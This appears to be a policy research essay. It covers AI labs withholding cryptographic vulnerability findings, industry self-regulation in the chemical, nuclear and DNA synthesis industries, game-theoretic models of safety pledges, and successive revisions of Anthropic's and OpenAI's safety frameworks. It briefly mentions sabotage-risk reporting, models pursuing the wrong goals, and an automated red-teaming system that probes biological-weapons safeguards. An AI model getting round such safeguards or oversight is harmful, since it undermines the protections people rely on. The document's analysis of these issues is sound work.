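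The withheld findings, which concern systems that people rely on now, are separate from the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattice problems are the mathematical basis of several post-quantum systems. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explained that the new quantum attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use. Publishing those results therefore put nobody in immediate danger and let other cryptographers examine them.

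Speculation that AI labs were holding back dangerous results on cryptography had spread before the companies spoke. On 28 November, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) discussed this speculation and gave a reason to doubt that the labs had made a breakthrough. Four days later, the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems in current use (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes how people filled in the missing details with increasingly dire guesses, including that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

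A public warning can also lead others to discover a secret sooner. Other researchers learned from the joint statement that the weaknesses exist, lie in the underlying mathematics, and can be found by AI models. Like the hurried changes to Linux, the statement gave outsiders a reason to look. But the companies could hardly have persuaded others to replace the affected systems without saying something.

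### The reported request to pause

Withholding results may not have satisfied the government. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to halt this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that private talks had been under way since the summer. Google had also reported faster-than-expected progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

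Accounts conflict on whether the companies then paused. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had. A day later, *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA on 8 December disputed reports that it had asked for one. It is therefore uncertain whether this was a voluntary moratorium as well as an embargo, and outsiders could not have checked whether anyone was keeping to it.

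The NSA was also considering formal restrictions, which could include security clearances for sensitive cryptography research and limits on commercial customers' use of AI to find weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The agency might also see findings first. Such rules would resemble the compulsory review that the study group rejected and Davida feared would come. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reported that large companies and independent experts thought controls on research would harm national security.

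Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argued against slowing discovery. She supports disclosing discoveries carefully when they threaten systems in use, and allowing time to repair those systems, but she distinguishes this from slowing the research. Cryptographers trust a code because many people have tried and failed to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

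If the companies stop looking, the only people still searching may be those who would not warn anybody. But continuing to look creates results that can be stolen, and VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work. Suppose an adversary would need an average of three years to find a weakness alone, or two years to steal it from a company that already had it. Once the company finds the weakness, the adversary can try both, and its expected wait falls from 36 months to about 14. The discovery still helps defenders if the warning cuts the time they need to replace the affected systems by more than 60 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have moved their own replacement up from several years away to the first half of 2027, which may meet that condition. Organizations that respond more slowly could end up worse off.

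### What two discoveries in a short time imply

The time between the two companies' discoveries is a rough measure of how long such a secret can last. If it was three months, the best single estimate of the average wait for another lab to make the discovery would also be about three months. But one interval is very weak evidence, and an average anywhere from one month to almost five years would be reasonably consistent with it.

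The searches were probably not independent either. Both companies made their discoveries while testing new models, so they may have reached the necessary AI capability at about the same time. How long the secret lasts would then depend mainly on how soon another developer builds a comparable model. If that developer also reports its findings privately, the embargo can continue with that developer included, as happened with Meltdown. A foreign government's laboratory, however, would have little reason to report anything.

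The joint statement also leaves open whether the companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, at least two competitors made the same discovery within months of each other. If they found different ones, many more may remain, and an attacker needs only one. Withholding offers limited protection in either case.

The secret may still last long enough to be useful. If the next outside discovery takes two years on average, the secret has about a 75 percent chance of lasting until the end of June 2027, when the companies expect to have replaced their own systems. If it takes six months on average, the chance is about a third. Many other organizations will need longer to replace theirs, and replacing a code does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

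## Free riders in industry codes, and what inspection and penalties change

An industry code can fail because of its own members, whereas a publication embargo fails when an outsider makes the same discovery. A firm can join a code and benefit from the reputation that membership brings without changing how it operates. Such a firm is a free rider, because it benefits from others' restraint without practicing any. The chemical, nuclear power and DNA synthesis industries all wrote codes because one company's disaster could damage the rest, but they differed in how they checked on members and how they treated those that fell short.

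### Why an unchecked code attracts the wrong firms

Suppose membership in a code is worth 8 to a firm, because customers, neighbors and regulators trust members more. Following the code costs a clean firm 2 and a dirty firm 12. If inspectors expel members that don't follow it, a clean firm gains 6 by joining and a dirty firm would lose 4, so only clean firms join. Without inspectors, a dirty firm can join, change nothing and gain 8, which is more than the 6 a clean firm gains by following the code.

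A code without checks attracts firms that want its good name but do not intend to comply, which economists call adverse selection. The problem can grow. If outsiders value membership according to the share of members that comply, it is worth 4 when half of them do and 2 when a quarter do, and at that point a clean firm gains nothing by joining and following the rules. Clean members may also stop complying because nobody checks them either, a problem known as moral hazard.

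Dirty firms may want the good reputation that membership brings more than clean firms do. King and Lenox argued in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that dirty firms are more likely targets for lawsuits, regulators and environmental groups, and that membership gives them something to point to after an accident. Dirty firms may also have honest reasons to join, because a firm that has not yet made the easy improvements has the most to learn from other members.

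### Responsible Care

The chemical industry adopted its code, Responsible Care, after the 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

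The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, made the code a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. A company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." The association could expel a persistent violator, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

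King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount they expected for its size and line of business.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members in 1990. This alone is weak evidence of adverse selection, because many of them probably belonged to the association before it had a code. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide better evidence. They also tended to pollute more than firms that stayed out, though the difference was smaller, so the code seems to have attracted some heavier polluters. The firms that left also tended to pollute more than those that stayed out, and King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations.

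Membership did not speed up improvement either. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, nonmembers reduced their emissions about 11 percentage points a year faster than before, while members reduced theirs only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it.

Members also improved more slowly than nonmembers when King and Lenox measured each firm against its expected emissions. The gap was about a twentieth of a standard deviation a year, and it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. The evidence that membership brought no visible benefit is stronger than the evidence that it made firms worse.

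In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had not properly accounted for why firms joined. The code would look less effective than it is if firms joined for help because they expected trouble reducing their pollution, and more effective than it is if they joined for the credit when they were about to clean up anyway.

To separate the code's effect from these reasons, they needed something that affected a plant's membership but not its pollution, and they found it in the other plants its owner ran. If regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join the code, and its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly change pollution in Louisiana. (The method assumes that what Dow learns at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another.)

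A study of 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership brought no average reduction in pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to that of similar nonmembers, enough to cancel more than a year of average progress. The code helped a small group of plants, but a much larger group did worse. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms.

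According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), some researchers find voluntary pollution programs quite effective, while others find them "ineffective at best" or even counterproductive, and both studies of Responsible Care are among the most negative. The evidence on accidents is more favorable, possibly because an explosion is an obvious loss to the plant's owner, whereas neighbors bear much of the harm from pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants with a similar method and found that the code improved members' safety. Their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the annual losses from American chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion.

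These results all come from years when members assessed their own compliance. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security program with outside verification. From 2005, every member had to obtain independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* examines how this affected accidents by comparing members with similar nonmembers before and after the change, at 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010. This comparison cannot easily separate the effect of certification from the effects of the other reforms, which members had adopted only a few years earlier.

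People also disagree about whether pressure from fellow executives can replace formal penalties. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, attributes Responsible Care's success more to informal pressure and shared norms than to the threat of expulsion. King and Lenox had concluded that such pressure was too weak. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programs rely on activists or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and on impartial checks of compliance. The nuclear power industry faced pressure both from fellow executives and from outside the industry.

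### Nuclear plants as one another's hostages

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict federal standards and told the nuclear industry to set and police its own as well. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which electric utilities fund according to how many reactors they own.

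INPO inspects each nuclear site every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* describes teams of about 20 people who spend two weeks studying a site's data, two weeks at the site and up to two weeks reviewing their findings. About a third are permanent inspectors, another third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection alone. INPO matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. It also discourages checklists, which might lead plants to tick boxes instead of looking for danger.

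INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities, 26 of them in 2011, in a private room and reveals every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 must explain why on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates only the sites that received a 1. One former nuclear executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

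The grades also affect utilities' insurance premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the industry jointly owns, reviews the grades at least once a year and charges sites with top grades less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and might lose its coverage. None had ever left. Membership is therefore voluntary in law, but a utility could hardly operate without it.

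INPO keeps its grades from the public, but it reports serious problems to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a plant to close. Beginning in December 1984, INPO's inspectors found widespread failings at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. INPO scheduled more inspections and sent critical letters, and the NRC eventually ordered a shutdown. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

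The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that the nuclear industry's attitude changed because utilities believed, after Three Mile Island, that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. The blogger Devanney adds that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, made the plants "the effective insurers of each other."

Sharing the losses from an accident does not by itself make a utility careful. Suppose an accident at any plant would cost each of 26 utilities 100, and one utility could lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point by spending 5 on a precaution. The precaution is worth 1 to that utility and 25 to the others combined, so the utility won't pay for it alone, but the others have good reason to insist on it. They need to know which plant is skimping and have some way to make its owner lose more than 4 by refusing.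 INPO's inspections identify the plant, and the grades, insurance premiums and threat of closure provide the penalty.

By 2011 the industry's plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns, and their rate of radiation accidents was about a sixth of its level in the 1980s. It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused, because nearly every utility joined at about the same time, leaving no group of nonmembers for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger noted this difficulty in studying codes in concentrated industries. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and asked whether it can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The Peach Bottom case shows that INPO could act against a member, although it did so with a regulator's help.

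Other industries would struggle to copy the arrangement. King and Lenox point out that few companies were involved and that government regulation limited competition among them. A utility could lend its best people to inspect another utility without helping a rival take its customers. When the oil spill commission considered a similar institute for offshore drilling, the federal official overseeing the industry warned that inspections might expose companies' confidential technology to competitors. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* added that joint action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities.

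Nuclear utilities did not cooperate closely before 1979 either. The commission quotes Rees as saying that officials remembered each utility as an "island unto itself." The accident that year gave them a common interest they could no longer ignore, and the industry survived it. In fields where the first serious accident may be the disaster that a code is meant to prevent, rivals would have to build such an institution before an accident made their common interest clear.

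### How DNA makers came to screen their orders

DNA synthesis companies began regulating themselves before a disaster occurred. A scientist can type a gene's sequence into a company's website and receive the DNA by express mail. *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 article by Jonathan Tucker in *Issues in Science and Technology*, explains that by 2008 scientists had used synthetic DNA to recreate poliovirus, the 1918 influenza virus and the SARS virus, and that a terrorist might try to do the same.

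Some companies therefore began to screen orders. Their software compared each requested sequence with those of known pathogens. If it found a close match, an expert examined what the sequence did, who had ordered it and why. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered 30 percent of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever. The supplier, Blue Heron, filled the order after concluding that the laboratory probably wanted it for a vaccine.

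In 2009 the gene synthesis industry disagreed about whether experts were needed to screen orders. Five German companies had drafted a code that kept the experts. The two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 and GENEART, proposed a faster, cheaper automated system that would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, helped write the German group's code. In an article that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he said he feared "a race to the bottom", in which a single company with a lower standard could drag down the rest.

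The cheaper proposal met strong resistance because it would have caught less than the methods companies were already using, and its supporters backed down by September. Scientific American's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reported that the German group finished its code in November and that its five members pledged to adopt it. Two weeks later, DNA2.0, GENEART and three other companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). These five companies had about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, and their protocol also required experts to review suspicious matches. Tucker found the two codes nearly identical in substance. The large companies had wanted to control the rules, and they could do that while accepting the stricter standard.

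Tucker argued that these companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Screening was cheap compared with their other costs, so a company that dropped it could not cut its prices much. Illegal orders were too few to keep a company in business. Large customers could also insist on screening, and the drug company AstraZeneca already did.

His argument depends on how much screening costs and how many customers demand it. Suppose a supplier earns 20 on each order before paying for screening. If screening costs 2, dropping it raises profit only when fewer than 10 percent of orders come from customers who insist on it. If screening costs 10, that threshold rises to 50 percent. A supplier that sells mainly to small laboratories may have a strong reason to cheat even when the largest companies do not.

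The two largest suppliers tried to do without the experts because of the cost. At a workshop in January 2010, a participant warned that if the US government endorsed a weaker method, companies that favored cheap screening would adopt it and the others would follow to stay competitive. The government still kept its guidance voluntary, partly because it feared that binding rules would put American suppliers at a disadvantage abroad.

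### Firms outside the group, and the move toward law

The IGSC grew to 23 members by 2022. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a company had to demonstrate that it could screen before it could join, and it was not required to pass another test later. An entrance test reduces adverse selection by keeping out companies that cannot screen, but it does not stop a member from becoming careless afterward. In 2009, the German group had considered a better check, which was to send companies fake orders for dangerous sequences and see which ones filled them.

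The larger weakness was that suppliers outside the group could fill orders that members refused, so even one such company reduced the protection that the members' screening provided. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) proposes targets for 2030 that suggest how much remained to be done. More than 80 percent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent would recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

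Even if each supplier caught 90 percent of dangerous orders, an attacker who could try ten suppliers without consequences would have about a 65 percent chance of finding one that missed the danger. If the first refusal brought a police investigation, the chance would be closer to 10 percent. Refusing an order therefore protects far less than refusing and reporting it. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep outsiders from learning which suppliers are weakest, which limits what the public can learn about compliance.

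On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of synthetic DNA orders a condition of federal research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules, which will take full effect in October 2027. Researchers with federal life science grants will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and screen every sequence of 50 or more DNA letters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the suppliers and their software, replacing what NTI calls "a patchwork of self-attestation." A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

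The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that serves only them still has little reason to pay for screening. NTI notes that, according to the policy's preamble, responsible companies have had to compete with companies that skip safeguards. This weakens Tucker's claim that nobody gains by defecting. Major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market, and both houses of Congress had bills before them in November. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, says industry support is one reason legislation has gained momentum, but warns that the industry could gain too much influence over its regulators. She also suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep their American customers.

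*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports other gaps that scientists have identified. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could order many fragments shorter than 50 letters from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover only new desktop machines, while many older ones remain in use. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the work.

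### A model of pledges and penalties

Game theorists have studied a race to develop AI in which firms may pledge to be safe and face a penalty if they break the pledge. A simplified version can show when a pledge changes behavior and when it only changes who signs. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and a new race begins when one ends. If both firms are careful, each race takes a year and each firm wins half the races, earning 50 a year on average. A hasty firm works one and a half times as fast and always beats a careful one, but each win carries a chance p of a disaster that destroys its winnings.

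A lone hasty firm then earns 150(1 − p) a year, and its careful rival earns nothing. Two hasty firms earn 75(1 − p) each. If p is below one third, both firms earn more when both rush than when both are careful. Between one third and two thirds, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above two thirds, they are in an assurance game.

Now let each firm choose among three strategies when p is one half. It can sign a pledge and keep it, sign and cheat, or refuse to sign. The pledge takes effect only if both sign, and otherwise both rush. A signer that cheats pays a penalty, F. The table gives the yearly payoff to the firm on the left:

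| | Rival signs and keeps | Rival signs and cheats | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and keeps | 50 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Signs and cheats | 75 − F | 37.5 − F | 37.5 |
| Refuses | 37.5 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Without a penalty, a firm does at least as well by signing the pledge and cheating as by keeping it or openly refusing to sign, whatever its rival does. Both firms can sign, cheat and earn 37.5 each, the same as without a pledge. When the penalty F is more than 25, a firm that expects its rival to keep the pledge does best by keeping it too. When F is more than 37.5, a firm that wants to rush does better by openly refusing than by signing and cheating. This removes the adverse selection, so firms can believe a rival's signature.

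These figures hold only if somebody always catches the cheat. If inspectors catch only one in four, the penalty has to be four times as large, or more than 150, to have the same effect. Somebody must also be willing to impose it. If punishing takes money or time, each rival would prefer that another did it, which is one reason to leave the job to a common body or a government. Such a penalty punishes a breach without requiring rivals to become less careful, unlike the threats that sustain restraint in repeated games.

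The pledge also depends on what happens to firms that refuse to sign. In the table, a refuser earns only 37.5 because its rival stops being careful too. If the danger is so great that signers would remain careful anyway, the refuser earns 75, and a penalty that applies only to signers would drive firms out of the agreement. Firms outside the agreement therefore have to face some penalty as well. Nuclear utilities face one through their insurer, and DNA suppliers that do not screen lose sales when customers or the government refuse to buy from them.

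The game theorists' fuller model also gives a reason not to punish all risky work. If p is only 20 percent, two hasty firms earn 60 each and two careful ones earn 50, so a penalty on haste would leave both worse off. If signing is optional, firms can avoid this loss, while a pledge with penalties still restrains them when haste would hurt them both. The researchers found that such pledges led to socially good outcomes throughout the short races they considered. In the simplified version, however, p counts only the firms' own losses. If a disaster would also harm the public, firms may refuse a pledge that everyone else needs them to sign.

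The three industries differ in most of the conditions that this model and the studies above suggest are important:

| | Chemicals, before outside certification | Nuclear power | DNA synthesis, before the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members graded themselves | Expert teams visited every two years | IGSC members passed a test on joining, with no required retest |
| Penalty | Expulsion, which the association had never used by 2000 | Pressure from other chief executives, costlier insurance, closure by the regulator | Loss of customers that required screening |
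| Shared fate | A common reputation | A common reputation, shared insurance and the threat of closure | A common reputation, and exposure to any supplier that did not screen |
| Rivalry | About 1,500 firms, most of them outside the code | 26 utilities in 2011, with regulation limiting competition | Strong price competition, with five firms holding about 80 percent of capacity in 2009 |
| Outcome | No measurable cut in pollution, but a better result on accidents | A much better safety record, with no nonmembers for comparison | The stricter standard won, but some suppliers stayed outside it |

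## How AI companies rewrite their own safety promises

An AI company writes its own safety policy, decides what the words mean, judges whether it has complied, and amends the text when it chooses, so it can weaken a promise without breaking it. A nuclear utility, by contrast, gets its safety grade from outside inspectors.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best place to study how AI companies rewrite their safety promises, because Anthropic publishes each version and explains the changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. As of 2 December 2026, the newest version Anthropic listed was 3.4, from July.

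### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. If a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to apply a stricter level of protection against misuse and theft. The policy defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. In a passage that GovAI quotes, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

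Anthropic later explained that it had also hoped to start a "race to the top" in which other companies would copy the policy and governments would eventually turn it into law. Each time a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have evidence to persuade others to act. It expected some of the later safeguards to be too hard for one company alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

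Anthropic's promise allowed for exceptions from the start. A footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, set a much weaker condition. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and it would then press the US government to regulate. A company in a race will face a close rival with weaker safeguards far more often than a global emergency.

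### Eight amendments

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and GovAI's commentary show changes in both directions:

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exit; regular testing every six months instead of three; one autonomy threshold no longer triggers safeguards | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; more internal review |
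| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | A threshold for helping state weapons programs |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No duty to pause; the most demanding safeguards become recommendations | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1, April 2026 | | Clearer research threshold |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
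| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel weapons threshold requires AI that can replace rare experts | The same threshold covers less destructive weapons than before |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer employees see unredacted reports; a narrower research threshold | Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Most of the looser terms came with a technical reason unrelated to rivals. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found several small lapses. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In the same document, it judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and doubled the interval between tests so that its staff would not have to rush. The change may well have produced better tests, but it also meant that the company had assessed its own breach and then relaxed the rule it had broken.

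The timing of version 2.2 is more suspicious. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop, in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect. The company argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just as the old wording was about to become expensive to follow.

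### A threshold that moved as the models approached it

The threshold for automated research has changed the most. In 2025 the lower of its two levels applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model had reached that level, the company would have had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue the wrong goals.

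On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this level. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0, Anthropic removed the lower level and the duty to make an affirmative case. The remaining threshold applied to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

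Anthropic redefined this threshold in April and again in July. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace seen without significant help from AI and the pace the company would otherwise expect. Automation must plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Steady progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI tools were offsetting a slowdown from other causes.

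Because progress multiplies, doubling its pace squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's baseline example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. At double that pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold.

In August, Anthropic reported that AI progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the confidential version of the report. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. With a ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain and a factor of two an 81-fold gain, a difference that nobody can measure reliably. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but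 found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that the threshold had been met. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had stated that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. The 2023 design would have required a company to stop if it reached a threshold without the matching safeguards, but the current text requires it to carry out its own plans and report on them.

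### What still binds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.0, separated what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry measures, it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Version 3.4 keeps this division, and its promises fall into three groups:

| Status | Promises |
|---|---|
| Apply whatever rivals do | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons; a risk report every three to six months; outside review of heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models; a yearly outside check on procedures |
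| Depend on rivals | Delaying development and release in two situations; an effort to match a rival's better safeguards |
| Goals or recommendations | The targets in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap; security strong enough to resist well-resourced states; a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |

Even the top row applies only until the next amendment, which doesn't require agreement from anyone outside the company's own structure. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body that gained powers in version 3.2.

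The wording also makes it hard to tell promises from goals. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic writes that it "will" complete ambitious security projects and keep AI-searchable records of all critical development work. But these items come from the Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic describes elsewhere as "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. In October 2026, it reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met one target almost three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. It had tested the system against the results of its bounty program for outside hackers. This is real work with a measurable result, but Anthropic chose the target, the date and the comparison.

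An appendix lists Anthropic's promises that depend on what its rivals do. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. This promise ends when the company believes it has lost its lead. Anthropic will also delay if there is "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

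Under these clauses, Anthropic has no duty to delay if a rival is close behind and even one competitor cannot show that it is safe. This is the most important gap, because close races are the dangerous ones in the race models described earlier. The word "every" also makes the second clause hard to trigger. Suppose there are five relevant competitors and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a convincing case. The chance that all five can is only 33 percent, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they can. In the assurance game at the start, by contrast, a party would hold back if it thought its rival was at least as likely as not to do the same.

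Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which clause applies. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and version 3.1 made explicit that it remains free to do so. But a collective commitment depends on what rivals expect of each other, and a company's freedom to pause gives its rivals little reason to expect that it will.

GovAI also points out that Anthropic's old policy started from strong safeguards, which the company could lower if others did not keep up. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and will add more if others do, or if it has a clear lead. If every company starts with strong safeguards and lowers them only after a rival does, they all stay strong until someone moves first, whereas if every company starts with weak safeguards and waits for the others to add more, they all stay weak. These are the two stable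 outcomes of the assurance game, and the starting point can determine which one occurs.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy. The policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

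Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Politicians had turned toward competitiveness and economic growth, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety. The last reason was that no company could achieve some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on the theft of AI models, which described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

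The ambiguity is a real problem, as the threshold experiments described earlier suggest. But it does not explain the rewrite alone, because Anthropic had already handled one ambiguous case cautiously when it adopted ASL-3 in May 2025 without being certain that its models required it. Anthropic reported that the cost of ASL-3 was reasonable. The next level would have cost far more and might have been impossible to meet.

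If crossing a safety threshold requires a costly response, a company also has a reason not to admit that it has crossed one. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that its model has crossed a threshold. Declaring this would force a pause that costs 100, while silence would cost 120 if someone later proved the crossing. The expected cost of silence is 60, so the company stays silent. If declaring cost only 20, it would declare. GovAI reports this as one of the arguments for version 3.0, and Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 fits it. Anthropic announced that it had met its most serious threshold after greatly reducing the cost of doing so, though whether that is progress depends on what anyone does with the information.

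### When every company takes the others as its baseline

Anthropic's largest rivals have written similar conditions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a system with comparably dangerous abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the reduction publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

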